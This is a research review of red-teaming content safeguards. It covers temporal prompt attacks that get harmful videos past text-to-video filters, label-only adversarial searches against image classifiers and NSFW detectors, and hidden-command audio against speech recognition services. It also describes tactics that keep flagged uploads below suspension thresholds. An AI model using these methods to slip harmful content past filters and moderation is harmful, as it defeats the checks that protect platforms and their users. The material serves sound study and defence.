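A video can convey blocked content through the order of its frames. If a filter blocks pictures of the word "cat", a video could show a sign with the letter C, then A, then T, and no single frame would contain the word. Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) called this temporal risk in *T2VSafetyBench* and described three forms of it: an action that becomes harmful as it unfolds, an object that changes into something else, and elements such as subtitles that are harmful only when the viewer connects them.

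At the time, most video generators were too weak to produce such sequences. Human raters found temporal harm in 90.6% of the relevant videos from one generator, Pika, but in fewer than 5% of those from each of the other three. The risk has presumably grown as generators have improved.

He, Hou and colleagues (2025) built TEAR, a system that automatically searches for prompts that seem harmless but produce harmful videos. It trains a language model on pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request and a harmless-sounding version that describes events in order. The researchers kept a pair only if text classifiers accepted the new version and a judge found its video harmful.

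Reinforcement learning then uses two rewards. The first covers the prompt, which earns more if a classifier finds it inoffensive and if its embedding is close to the average of sample prompts written in the time-ordered style. The second covers the video:

$$R_{\text{video}} = \min\left(\beta,\ \frac{g_{\text{match}} - \gamma_1}{\theta_1} + \frac{g_{\text{flow}} - \gamma_2}{\theta_2}\right)$$

An encoder turns the frames, in order, into a sequence of features. $g_{\text{match}}$ uses these features to measure how well the whole video fits the original harmful request, and $g_{\text{flow}}$ uses them to measure how consistent the video is from one moment to the next. The constants $\gamma$ and $\theta$ adjust the scale of each score, and $\beta$ caps the total. With invented values, a match of 0.7 might become (0.7 − 0.5)/0.1 = 2 and a flow of 0.6 might become (0.6 − 0.5)/0.2 = 0.5. A cap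 of 2 would then reduce their sum from 2.5 to 2.

This scoring can distinguish C, A, T from T, A, C, whereas averaging three separate frame scores would give the same result for both. After training, a video-understanding model reviews each result and revises the prompt. Success rates started between 57% and 71%, depending on the target, and reached 83% to 95% after eight rounds of revision.

He and colleagues began with 390 harmful requests in six categories. They tested TEAR on two open generators and compared it with adapted image methods and fixed prompts from T2VSafetyBench.

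| Method | Success on Hunyuan-Video | Success on Wan 2.2 | Hunyuan-Video prompts that passed Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEAR | 82.3% | 80.5% | 95.6% |
| FLIRT | 57.2% | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| ART | 52.6% | 49.7% | 92.7% |
| T2VSafetyBench prompts | 40.8% | 37.2% | 54.0% |

TEAR's tests also covered three commercial services: Google's Veo 3.1, MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3 and Luma's Ray-2. The services' filters allowed nearly all of TEAR's prompts, and success rates were generally at least 85% in most categories. Prompts developed on one of the five generators worked on a different one 76.4% of the time, on average.

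It is unclear how much of this harm depended on the sequence of frames. Neither reward measures whether the individual frames are harmless, and a video counted as a success whenever GPT-4o classified it as harmful. Gore, one of the six categories, is usually visible in a single frame.

In TEAR, He and colleagues followed the judging method of T2VSafetyBench, which shows the judge one frame per second, so a typical clip of five to eight seconds becomes five to eight still pictures without sound. In 2024, Miao and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores correlated well with human ratings for temporal risk (0.889), but less well for illegal activities (0.682) and least well for disturbing content (0.602). On Hunyuan-Video, TEAR's success rate was highest for disturbing content and violence, at 61 of 65 requests each.

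### Why checking single frames is not enough

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, isolated the effect of order by shuffling the frames of each video. Suppose a filter gives frame $f_t$ a harm score $s(f_t)$ and blocks the video if the highest score exceeds a threshold. Its score for a video $V$ is

$$b(V) = \max_t s(f_t)$$

Shuffling changes the order of the scores but not their maximum. If the filter allows a harmless shuffled video, it must also allow the original, however harmful. No threshold can separate the two. The same is true of a filter that averages the features of all the frames before judging the video.

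The researchers tested this on an open video generator with a keyword filter and a frame filter they assembled themselves. The frame filter checked 8 of each video's 97 frames. For harmful actions that unfold over time, the original benchmark prompts got a harmful video past both filters for 32.7% of the targets, over four random seeds. Paraphrasing, splitting the prompt into scenes and an automated search brought no statistically significant improvement.

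Some of these videos contained a harmful frame that the filter had not sampled, and checking every frame would have caught them. But for 25% of the targets, the prompt produced a video in which every frame passed. Cao and colleagues showed videos to 110 people, who would have blocked 70.6% of the videos that passed the filter but only 16.0% of the same videos with their frames shuffled.

These results give less reason to think that TEAR's search found a hidden weakness, at least where a filter checks frames separately. When Cao and colleagues scored their own search on the seeds it had used to choose its prompts, it appeared to succeed 46.7% of the time, but the rate per generated video was 7.5%. Lucky seeds may have raised TEAR's success rates too, because it revises a prompt until its judge finds the video harmful.

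### Sound and picture together

Newer generators produce video and sound together, and a separate judge for each can miss harm that comes from the combination. Suppose a filter blocks insults to cats. A picture of a cat is acceptable, and so is a voice that calls something ugly, but a video that combines them insults the cat.

Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi2AV-Safety*, tested four such generators with 11,024 fixed requests that mixed text, pictures, sound and video. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, with its own filters on, produced the intended harm for 34.02% of the requests, compared with 91.65% for the open model LTX-2. Seedance's rate was 5.54% for requests that combined a picture, sound and video, but 65.87% for those that combined text, sound and video.

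Jiang and colleagues had planned to use three AI models that could process sound and video as judges. All three models agreed on only 62.29% of the outputs, and they missed some of the harm that came from sound and picture together. The researchers therefore had three experts label all 32,592 outputs, and all three experts agreed on 96.26%. Expert labelling is feasible for a fixed set of requests, but it is too slow for an automated search, which needs a judgement after nearly every query.

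## Image classifiers that return only a label

In tests of upload filters, a simple measurement of how much an altered copy differs from the original can often replace the judge. If a cat photograph is changed little enough, it still shows a cat.

A common measure is the distance between the two pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, with each value between 0 and 1. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at a distance of 10 a value typically changes by about 6.6 on a scale of 0 to 255.

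The search is difficult when the filter answers only "cat" or "no cat". *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) calls this the hard-label black-box setting. Almost any small change to a clear photograph of a cat leaves the label at "cat", so the tester can't tell a useful change from a useless one. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) notes that the label typically changes only near the decision boundary, so the search has to stay close to it.

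### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, start on the far side of the boundary. Their method, the Boundary Attack, begins with a picture that already has the wrong label, however different it looks, and moves it towards the original. In one of their examples the original is a tiger cat and the starting picture is a dalmatian. If any wrong label will do, the program can start from random noise. It then repeats four steps:

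1. Make a small random change to the current picture that keeps it at the same distance from the original.
2. Query the target. If the label is no longer "dalmatian", discard the change and try another.
3. If the label is still "dalmatian", move the picture slightly towards the original cat and query again.
4. Keep the new picture if the label is still "dalmatian".

The program adjusts the size of both moves as it goes. Next to a flat boundary, a random sideways move is about equally likely to land on either side. If far fewer than half of these moves keep the wrong label, the boundary curves too much for moves of that size, and the program makes them smaller. The search ends when the moves towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

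The search is slow because each successful forward move gains so little. If each one covers 1% of the remaining distance, the program needs 69 of them to halve the distance, plus all the failed attempts in between. Brendel and colleagues ran the search to the end on 20 pictures with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and it took an average of 1.2 million queries per picture. A leading method that uses gradients needed 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradient computations to find changes that were about equally small.

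Most of those queries make refinements that nobody would see. In the dalmatian example, about 10,000 queries were enough to produce a picture that the classifier still labelled "dalmatian" but that people clearly recognise as a cat, with no trace of the dog.

Brendel and colleagues also tested two commercial models from the company Clarifai, one that recognises over 500 brands and one that recognises over 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the researchers gave their program only the top name. They show five successful examples for each model. These models were harder to fool than the research classifiers. For most pictures the mean squared change was at least a thousandth, compared with about a ten-millionth on ResNet-50, so the typical change to a pixel was at least a hundred times larger. Some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise. The paper gives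 no query counts for Clarifai, and neither model was a content filter.

### Getting a direction from labels

The Boundary Attack throws away every change that fails, although a failure also contains information about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. Their program takes a picture $x$ on the boundary and adds many small random changes, or probes, to it. Each probe has a random direction $u_b$ of length 1 and a small size $\delta$. The label $\phi$ counts as +1 if the probe lands on the side the tester wants and −1 if it lands on the other side. The program multiplies each direction by its label and averages the results over $B$ probes:

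$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

Suppose a picture had only two pixel values, so that it was a point on a plane, and the boundary was a vertical line with the allowed pictures on its right. Four probes might give these results:

| Probe direction | Label | Direction × label |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | + | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | + | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | − | (0.6, −0.8) |
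| (−0.8, −0.6) | − | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Average | | (0.7, 0) |

The average points straight across the boundary to the allowed side. The two blocked probes contributed as much as the two allowed ones, because reversing a direction that leads to a block gives a useful direction.

The vertical parts cancel exactly in this example because the four probes are evenly spaced. Random probes leave an error that grows with the number of pixel values. For a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions and $B$ random probes, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true direction is roughly $\sqrt{2B/(\pi d)}$ when $B$ is much smaller than $d$. With 100 probes and 150,528 values, that is 0.02, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the true direction. It is still much better than a random guess, which has an average similarity of zero.

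HopSkipJump repeatedly finds a point on the boundary, estimates a direction from about 100 probes (more in later rounds), and steps in that direction, halving the step until the picture has the required label. It then returns to the boundary at a point that should be closer to the original. In practice, the point it probes from lies slightly to one side of the boundary, so one label is more common. The program corrects for this by subtracting the average label. If 70 of 100 probes return +1 and 30 return −1, the average is 0.4, so each +1 counts as 0.6 and each −1 as −1.4.

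The table shows the median distance that both methods reached on ResNet-50 with 100 pictures from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories.

| Queries | Any wrong label: Boundary Attack | Any wrong label: HopSkipJump | One chosen label: Boundary Attack | One chosen label: HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 9.8 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 82.9 | 38.8 |
| 20,000 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 40.9 | 11.0 |

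An ImageNet classifier has 999 wrong labels for each image, and the image is probably near the boundary with at least one of them. A content filter that only allows or flags has a single boundary, so the left half of the table may overstate how quickly a tester would get past a filter.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that, on ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed 4,555 queries to reach a median distance of 10 and HopSkipJump needed 1,752. In Chen and colleagues' test, the Boundary Attack was still at 32 after 5,000 queries. HopSkipJump was faster in both studies, but the Boundary Attack's speed seems to depend heavily on its settings or implementation.

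### Finding the boundary by halving

To find the boundary between a flagged picture and an allowed one, the program submits the picture halfway between them to the filter. If the filter flags it, the boundary lies between it and the allowed picture, and if not, between it and the flagged one. The program then repeats the step on that half. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries reduce a distance of 10 to about 0.01.

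Finding the boundary's position once takes only ten queries. But Opt, one of the methods that followed the Boundary Attack, measures the distance to the boundary along every direction it considers. Debenedetti and colleagues found that these measurements used 98% of Opt's queries.

Often the program only has to check whether a new direction is better than the current one, which takes a single query. If the boundary is 5 away in the current direction, the program tests the picture 5 away in the new direction. If the filter allows it, the boundary in the new direction is no further away. Rossi (2022), in *DeltaBound Attack*, puts a reasonable measurement of the distance to the boundary at four to eight queries, against one for a comparison. His method tests a point slightly closer than the current best, so it measures the distance only after finding a direction with a closer boundary.

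### Smaller query budgets

Later methods also restrict which changes the program may try. RayS raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount, so it only has to choose the sign for each value. It flips the signs in a large block of the picture, keeps the flip if the boundary gets closer, and moves on to smaller blocks. In Debenedetti and colleagues' test, RayS needed 328 queries to reach a median change of at most 8 brightness levels per value, while HopSkipJump needed 3,591.

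RayS still measures distances by halving, at about ten queries each. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, compare two new directions without measuring either. The program tries both at the same strength. If only one changes the label, that one is better. If both do, the program lowers the strength, and if neither does, it raises it. When each direction has a probability $a$ of changing the label at the chosen strength, and the two are independent, the chance of separating them is

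$$2a(1-a)$$

This is largest, at one half, when $a$ = 0.5. The best version of ADBA therefore picks the strength at which it expects half of all directions to work. It then needs an average of two attempts of two queries each, or four queries in total. The measured averages were between 3.4 and 3.9 queries.

This version succeeded on at least 99.3% of pictures for each of six classifiers when it was limited to 10,000 queries and could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels). It averaged 198 to 686 queries, depending on the classifier, compared with 470 to 1,244 for RayS.

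The same study reports a 12.7% success rate for HopSkipJump on ResNet-50, which is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' results. In their test, the median change had fallen to 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of the pictures should have met the limit of 0.05. A newer version of the classifier or different settings could explain some of the difference. The comparison with RayS is more convincing, since RayS also succeeded almost every time.

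*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2020) uses Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process, as in Bayesian red teaming, and a budget of 1,000 queries. But here the score is −1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes, and the search stops at the first 0. Every earlier score is therefore −1, so the scores can't show which failures came close. They only show which regions have been tried, and the search moves to a different region for the next change.

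A Gaussian process would also struggle with 150,528 values, so Shukla and colleagues search over coarse patterns and enlarge them to cover the whole picture. Each pattern has at most 18 × 18 values for each of the three colours, or 972 in total. By the formula above, a direction estimate from 100 probes would have a similarity of about 0.25 for 972 values, compared with 0.02 for 150,528.

On ResNet-50, with the same limit of 0.05 per value, the search succeeded on 67.5% of pictures, compared with 10.3% for Sign-OPT, a more efficient successor to Opt. The reported average of 46 queries covers only the successes. If each failure used the full 1,000 queries, the average over all pictures was about 356.

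The coarse patterns seem to matter about as much as the statistical model. In a test that limited the overall distance to 20, Sign-OPT succeeded on 43.5% of pictures and the Bayesian method on 66.7%. When Shukla and colleagues restricted Sign-OPT to similar coarse patterns, its success rate rose to 56.0%, closing about half the gap.

These figures are not directly comparable with the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries, because that attack kept shrinking the change to the image until it could not make it any smaller. ADBA and the Bayesian search stop as soon as the change is within a set limit.

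More recent work focuses on where the search starts. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a first search direction from the coarse and fine detail in the original picture, without any queries. It aims to make attacks with fewer than 100 queries practical and reports tests on commercial services as well as research models. For tests that need one particular wrong label, *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) starts from a real picture with that label and uses the edges in the image to bring it closer to the original. *GuidedRay* (2026) can use several pictures with the target label.

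### Why this works for pictures

These methods rely on pixel values varying almost continuously. Nearly every point between an image of a cat and an image of a dalmatian is a valid picture, so the program can halve the distance or take a smaller step whenever it needs to. A boundary search over words is much harder because prompts have no such midpoints.

The other property is that a starting point is easy to find. Any picture the filter allows will do, and it allows most ordinary pictures. After its first successful query, the program can stop at any time and return the closest allowed picture it has found. The prompt searches in earlier sections could use up their whole budget without succeeding once.

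### What changes when the target is a content filter

Someone testing a research classifier can query it any number of times without consequences, but a user who uploads a flagged picture to a platform can lose their account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count flagged queries separately. For ImageNet, they treated a picture as flagged if the classifier still gave it its original label. The table gives medians.

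| Method | Goal | Queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Distance of 10 | 4,555 | 84% |
| HopSkipJump | Distance of 10 | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | At most 8 levels per value | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | At most 8 levels per value | 328 | 74% |

A high share of flagged queries is hard to avoid, because the program learns most from a query when both answers are equally likely. If a platform suspends an account after ten violations, a search with half its queries flagged would end after about twenty uploads.

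A program can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more harmless ones. Suppose the boundary could be at any of 1,024 positions between an allowed picture and a flagged one. Repeatedly halving the range finds it in ten queries, about five of them flagged. Moving from the allowed side one position at a time produces only one flagged query but takes over 500 queries on average. With variations on this idea, Debenedetti and colleagues cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. In the most extreme case, the number of harmless queries rose at least 350-fold. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) describes a method that balances the two kinds of query according to how much more heavily flagged ones are weighted, and reports weighted totals up to 40% lower than those of earlier methods on standard research classifiers.

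Even the reduced numbers may be too high for a live platform. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. The queries are also all versions of the same picture. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes this similarity as a drawback of label-only methods, which often need up to tens of thousands of queries. A service that records past uploads can look for such a series. However, Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a detector of this kind, caught none of their searches.

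Rounding in image files is another obstacle, especially for HopSkipJump. At a distance of 10, its published formula gives probes that change a typical pixel value by less than a ten-thousandth of a brightness level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so rounding would leave all but a few of the 150,528 values unchanged. RayS and ADBA make much larger changes, so rounding should affect them less.

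A 2023 study by Debenedetti and colleagues includes the closest thing to a label-only test of real image moderation. They evaded a commercial detector of "not safe for work" images with a modified version of RayS; the original needed 2.2 times as many flagged queries. The result shows that the approach can work on a commercial safety classifier, but not that it would work through a platform's upload page, where there are also account limits and human reviewers. A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no label-only test of a deployed image moderation service, though companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

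### The LAION detector

In a 2025 test of a real image-safety classifier, the tester had more information than the label alone. LAION had used the classifier to remove about 176 million images, or 3%, from LAION-5B, its collection of captioned pictures. The classifier is a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder, trained on 240,000 examples of safe and unsafe pictures.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) assumed that the tester has the detector's public CLIP encoder but not the small network on top of it. Their program used the encoder's gradients to alter each unsafe picture until its embedding was as close as possible to those of 16 safe pictures. It could change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. The search used CLIP as a partial surrogate for the detector and sent the detector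 no queries.

The share of unsafe pictures that the detector caught fell from 99.6% to 28.2%, and to zero when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The detector is very accurate on ordinary pictures, but most unsafe ones have a nearly identical version that it allows. A label-only search would look for the same kind of picture, but this test can't show how many queries it would need. Stable Diffusion's filter also compares CLIP embeddings, so it may have a similar weakness.

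Croce and colleagues also tested a defence. They trained a version of CLIP to give almost the same embedding when a picture changes slightly, and built a simple detector that gives each new picture the label of the most similar picture in a small labelled set. They combined this detector with LAION's and flagged a picture if either detector flagged it.

| Detector | Unsafe pictures caught | Unsafe pictures caught after alteration | Unaltered safe pictures allowed |
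|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% |
| Detector with the retrained CLIP | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| Both combined | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% |

The combined detector wrongly flags about one in ten safe pictures, compared with one in 56 for LAION's detector alone. That rate may be acceptable for cleaning a collection of several billion pictures, where losing some harmless ones does little damage, but it would be high for a platform that removes its users' uploads.

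## Speech recognition services that return only a transcript

Many speech recognition services return only a transcript of the recording. Testers look for recordings whose transcript differs from what a person hears. For example, a listener might hear a song while the service returns "open the door". This is a recognition error rather than a filter miss, because it doesn't require harmful content or a content filter.

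Such errors still have harmful uses. A hidden command could operate someone's voice assistant. *ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes videos whose automatic subtitles show offensive text that nobody said. If a platform moderates speech by checking transcripts, a recognition error can also make the filter miss harmful content.

In some tests, any wrong transcript counts as a failure. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), for instance, aims for a high rate of wrong words in audio that people still hear as the original speech. Other tests require the service to return one chosen phrase, which is much harder to achieve. The same methods work on speaker recognition services, where the failure is mistaking one person's voice for another's.

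### Confidence scores

Some services return a confidence score with each transcript. Early testers relied on these scores to guide their searches, because a score can change even when the transcript doesn't. One early method needed the last-layer output of an open model, which commercial services don't provide. Another, Devil's Whisper, made about 1,500 queries to commercial services and used their confidence scores to help train a surrogate model.

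*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that ordinary customers have little use for these scores, so a provider could block such methods by withholding them. At the time, Google and Microsoft returned scores for speech recognition, while Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek returned only the transcript. For speaker recognition, Microsoft gave one of three confidence levels, and Jingdong only accepted or rejected the voice. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that speech services typically gave no scores.

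Zheng and colleagues reran Devil's Whisper with ten phrases on each of five services. It succeeded with 13 of 20 phrases on the two services that returned scores. On the other three, where they had to leave out the step that uses scores, it succeeded with 14 of 30. The difference is small, given that results for single services ranged from three to eight out of ten. FakeBob, a score-based method for speaker recognition, succeeded in 4 of 800 attempts on commercial services.

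### What Occam measures

Zheng and colleagues designed their own method, Occam, to use only the final transcript or the final decision about the speaker. Suppose $x$ is the original recording, $x'$ an altered copy, $f(x')$ the service's transcript of it, and $y$ the phrase the tester wants. Occam tries to minimise

$$L(x') = \begin{cases} D(x', x) & \text{if } f(x') = y \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

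where $D$ is the distance between the two recordings. The tester can compute $D$ without the service, so the service contributes only a yes or no: whether the transcript matches the phrase exactly.

A transcript could tell the tester more than that. Suppose the original is a piano piece, the chosen phrase is "feed the cat", and the best recording so far is at a distance of 5.0. Four candidates might give these invented results:

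| Candidate | Transcript | Distance from the piano piece | Value of $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "feed the cat" | 4.8 | 4.8, the new best |
| B | "feed the bat" | 4.5 | Infinite |
| C | No words | 4.5 | Infinite |
| D | Not needed | 5.3 | Rejected without a query |

B has two of the three words right and is probably closer to success than C, but Occam treats them alike. Other methods use partly correct transcripts. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) describes an earlier one, by Khare and colleagues, that scores each candidate by how closely its transcript matches the chosen phrase.

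Occam can manage without partial credit because it starts from a success, as the Boundary Attack does with pictures. Its first recording is a synthetic voice speaking the chosen phrase, which the service already transcribes correctly. For speaker recognition, it starts from a recording of the person to be imitated. The program finds the decision boundary between this recording and the original by repeated halving, and then proposes candidates of the form

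$$x' = x^* + \mu(x - x^*) + z$$

Here $x^*$ is the best recording so far, $\mu$ sets how far the candidate moves towards the original, and $z$ is random noise. The program keeps track of which parts of the recording it has changed successfully and makes larger random changes there later. After a success it multiplies $\mu$ by 1.5, and after a failure it divides $\mu$ by the fourth root of 1.5. One success and four failures leave $\mu$ unchanged, so $\mu$ settles where about one candidate in five succeeds.

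### Splitting the search

Digital speech often has 16,000 values per second, so a six-second clip has 96,000. Zheng and colleagues give this as one reason speech is harder to search than pictures, but they compare it with very small pictures. The photographs in the label-only image tests had more values than this clip. The need to match an exact phrase probably causes more of the difficulty, since almost every possible transcript is wrong.

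Occam uses cooperative co-evolution, which divides the values into groups and searches over one group at a time, holding the others at the best values found so far. With four groups, each search in the example would cover 24,000 values. The service needs a complete recording, so the program puts each altered group back into the whole before it sends a query.

The best grouping is hard to know in advance, so the program chooses among four rules: keep a fixed grouping, group values at random, or use its record of past changes to group similar values or to group different ones. It favours the rules that have recently reduced the distance most. It also runs short trials with half as many and twice as many groups, and changes the number if a trial does better.

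When its query budget runs out, the search stops and returns the closest successful recording it has found. This rule does not check whether a person would notice the hidden phrase.

### Results on commercial services

Occam succeeded in every test, but as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, this is little evidence of how well the method works, because it starts with a successful example and never replaces it with one that fails. The five other decision-only methods they ran also scored 100% for the same reason.

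The more useful result is how much noise remains. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the original recording with the power of the change:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|^2}{\|x' - x\|^2}$$

It is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means less added noise. Each row of the table covers ten test cases.

| Service and task | Queries per case | Occam | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
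|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, speech | 10,000 | 15.33 dB | 6.80 dB | 5.38 dB |
| Microsoft, speech | 30,000 | 10.74 dB | 8.71 dB | 4.59 dB |
| Alibaba, speech | 30,000 | 17.84 dB | 9.32 dB | 8.11 dB |
| Tencent, speech | 30,000 | 16.70 dB | 11.03 dB | 8.49 dB |
| iFlytek, speech | 30,000 | 11.22 dB | 6.78 dB | 5.08 dB |
| Microsoft, naming a chosen speaker | 10,000 | 14.31 dB | 7.13 dB | 4.87 dB |
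| Microsoft, naming any wrong speaker | 10,000 | 14.92 dB | 9.61 dB | 9.43 dB |
| Microsoft, verifying a speaker | 10,000 | 13.25 dB | 8.48 dB | 4.27 dB |
| Jingdong, verifying a speaker | 10,000 | 13.78 dB | 6.26 dB | 5.89 dB |

Occam's mean signal-to-noise ratio over the nine rows is 14.23 dB, so the original sound had about 26 times the power of the added noise. In the speech recognition tests, the original sound was a song, which hides a spoken phrase better than plain speech would. The power ratio ranges from about 12 on Microsoft's speech recognition service to about 61 on Alibaba's.

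The split seems to account for much of Occam's lead. The same kind of evolutionary search without the split averaged 7.11 dB on the five speech recognition services, compared with 14.37 dB for Occam. HopSkipJump performed much better than the Boundary Attack on pictures, but worse in all nine rows here.

When any wrong transcript counted as a success, 200 queries were enough for Occam. It reached signal-to-noise ratios between 28.68 and 40.46 dB, so the original audio had more than 700 times the power of the noise. Someone trying to confuse a transcript-based filter may need only a wrong transcript, although one with a single wrong word could still reveal the message.

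On Alibaba's service, only two of ten recordings with a chosen phrase still worked after Zheng and colleagues averaged each audio sample with its immediate neighbours, and none worked after they lowered the sampling rate to 12,000 per second and raised it again. But they had made the recordings without these defences in place. If a service smoothed every upload, Occam's queries would be smoothed too and its search could adapt, so these figures probably overstate the protection.

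Zheng and colleagues also played recordings made on a surrogate to five voice-controlled devices, which recognised the hidden commands about half the time.

### What listeners noticed

A high SNR doesn't guarantee that people will miss the phrase, since a quiet voice can stand out in a quiet passage. Zheng and colleagues asked 37 volunteers to classify songs altered by Occam as normal, noisy or containing talk. Averaged over the five speech recognition services, the volunteers heard talk in 27% of cases. They recognised more than half of the hidden phrase in 9% of cases after one hearing and 15% after two. However, these recordings took 200,000 queries each, far more than those in the table above, so they were probably less noisy.

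A second test, with 30 volunteers, is easier to apply to the main results because it sorts the recordings by SNR.

| SNR | Sounded normal | Heard talk | Recognised the phrase after one hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 dB | 36.0% | 25.7% | 3.3% |
| 14 dB | 27.7% | 37.0% | 6.7% |
| 12 dB | 14.3% | 58.7% | 14.0% |
| 10 dB | 8.7% | 75.3% | 26.3% |
| 8 dB | 4.3% | 84.7% | 31.0% |

At Occam's average signal-to-noise ratio of about 14 dB, more than a third of listeners would notice talking in the audio. Most would notice it at the 10.74 dB Occam reached on Microsoft's service.

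*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result for Occam. Its Occam recordings averaged 12.54 dB. Through loudspeakers, 38 participants heard speech in 79% of cases and recognised 29% of the commands on first hearing. With noise-cancelling headphones, they heard speech in 95% of cases and recognised 49% of the commands. Fang and colleagues were comparing Occam with their own method, but five of them had also worked on Occam, so they had little reason to make it look bad. On this evidence, many of the Occam recordings that fooled the service would not fool an attentive listener.

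### Fewer queries for an easier goal

Cheng and colleagues cite a cost of about $1,200 for 300,000 queries to Google's service. At that price, a recording that takes 30,000 queries would cost $120. Their own method, ALIF, needs about 35 queries per recording, but it only has to distort a spoken phrase until people can't understand it while the service still recognizes it. Occam has to hide a phrase in a particular song.

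ALIF makes its changes inside a text-to-speech model that the tester controls. It uses that model's gradients to distort the sound further, and queries the service only to check that the transcript is still exactly right. With the best settings, ALIF succeeded in 46 of 48 tests, which covered 12 phrases on each of four services (Amazon, Microsoft, iFlytek and Tencent). Cheng and colleagues made ten recordings for each phrase and kept the best, so the total was probably closer to 350 queries per phrase.

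Listeners could still make out some of the words despite the distortion. Twenty volunteers who tried to write down the phrases had an average word error rate of 80%, but the five native English speakers averaged 55%.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how long such recordings keep working. They made a set that worked on all four services in October 2022 and tried it again three months later. All of the recordings still worked on Amazon's service, 94% on Tencent's, 92% on Microsoft's and 74% on iFlytek's. An old recording may therefore fail when a tester reuses it, even though a new search would succeed.

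### Newer recognition systems

When Fang and colleagues reran Occam in 2024, it again succeeded with all ten phrases on each of four services: Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI's Whisper. As before, the success rate follows from Occam's design, so the average of 12.54 dB after 30,000 queries is better evidence. It suggests that the services had become only slightly harder to search, if at all.

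In the same study, Fang and colleagues' own method prepares recordings on four open surrogates and, unlike Occam, sends no queries to the target during the search. It also succeeded with all ten phrases on each service, where a phrase counted as a success if at least one of its recordings worked. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 21.91 dB, meaning the song had about 155 times as much power as the noise. Withholding confidence scores doesn't stop such methods, because they don't use the target's answers to build their recordings.

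Newer work has mostly moved away from Occam's task. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) uses surrogates to prepare recordings for current systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. *IO-RAE* (2026) alters speech to protect the speaker's privacy. In its test, Google's service had transcribed 50 recordings correctly, but it transcribed all of the altered versions wrongly. The test counted any wrong transcript that lost the key content as a success.

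Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, do search with transcripts alone, and they use the partial information that Occam discards. Their score is the share of the original's content words that survive in the transcript:

$$F = \frac{\text{number of original content words in the transcript}}{\text{number of content words in the original}}$$

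If "the cat sleeps on a warm carpet" becomes "the cap sleeps on a worn carpet", two of the four content words are unchanged and the score is 0.5. A second score measures how close the sound stays to the original. The program uses a text-to-speech model to vary how each speech sound is pronounced and looks for recordings that do well on both scores.

The search changed the transcript for 98 of 100 sentences, with an average of 5,067 queries. The target was Whisper tiny, a small open model, so the result may not apply to commercial services. Any change in the transcript counted as a success, although the search's goal was a transcript missing at least half of the content words.

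Ten listeners rated the altered recordings almost as clear as the originals (4.81 against 4.92 out of 5), but they did not write down what they heard. In one sentence, the transcript changed from "season" to "Caesar". If people also heard "Caesar" in the altered recording, the model made no mistake.

None of these 2026 tests repeats Occam's search for a chosen phrase on a commercial service, so the 2024 rerun is still the best evidence that the search works. The speaker recognition results are harder to update. According to *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), Microsoft and Amazon had restricted access to their speaker recognition services by early 2025, and two smaller companies did not approve the researchers' requests to run tests. The researchers used publicly available models instead.

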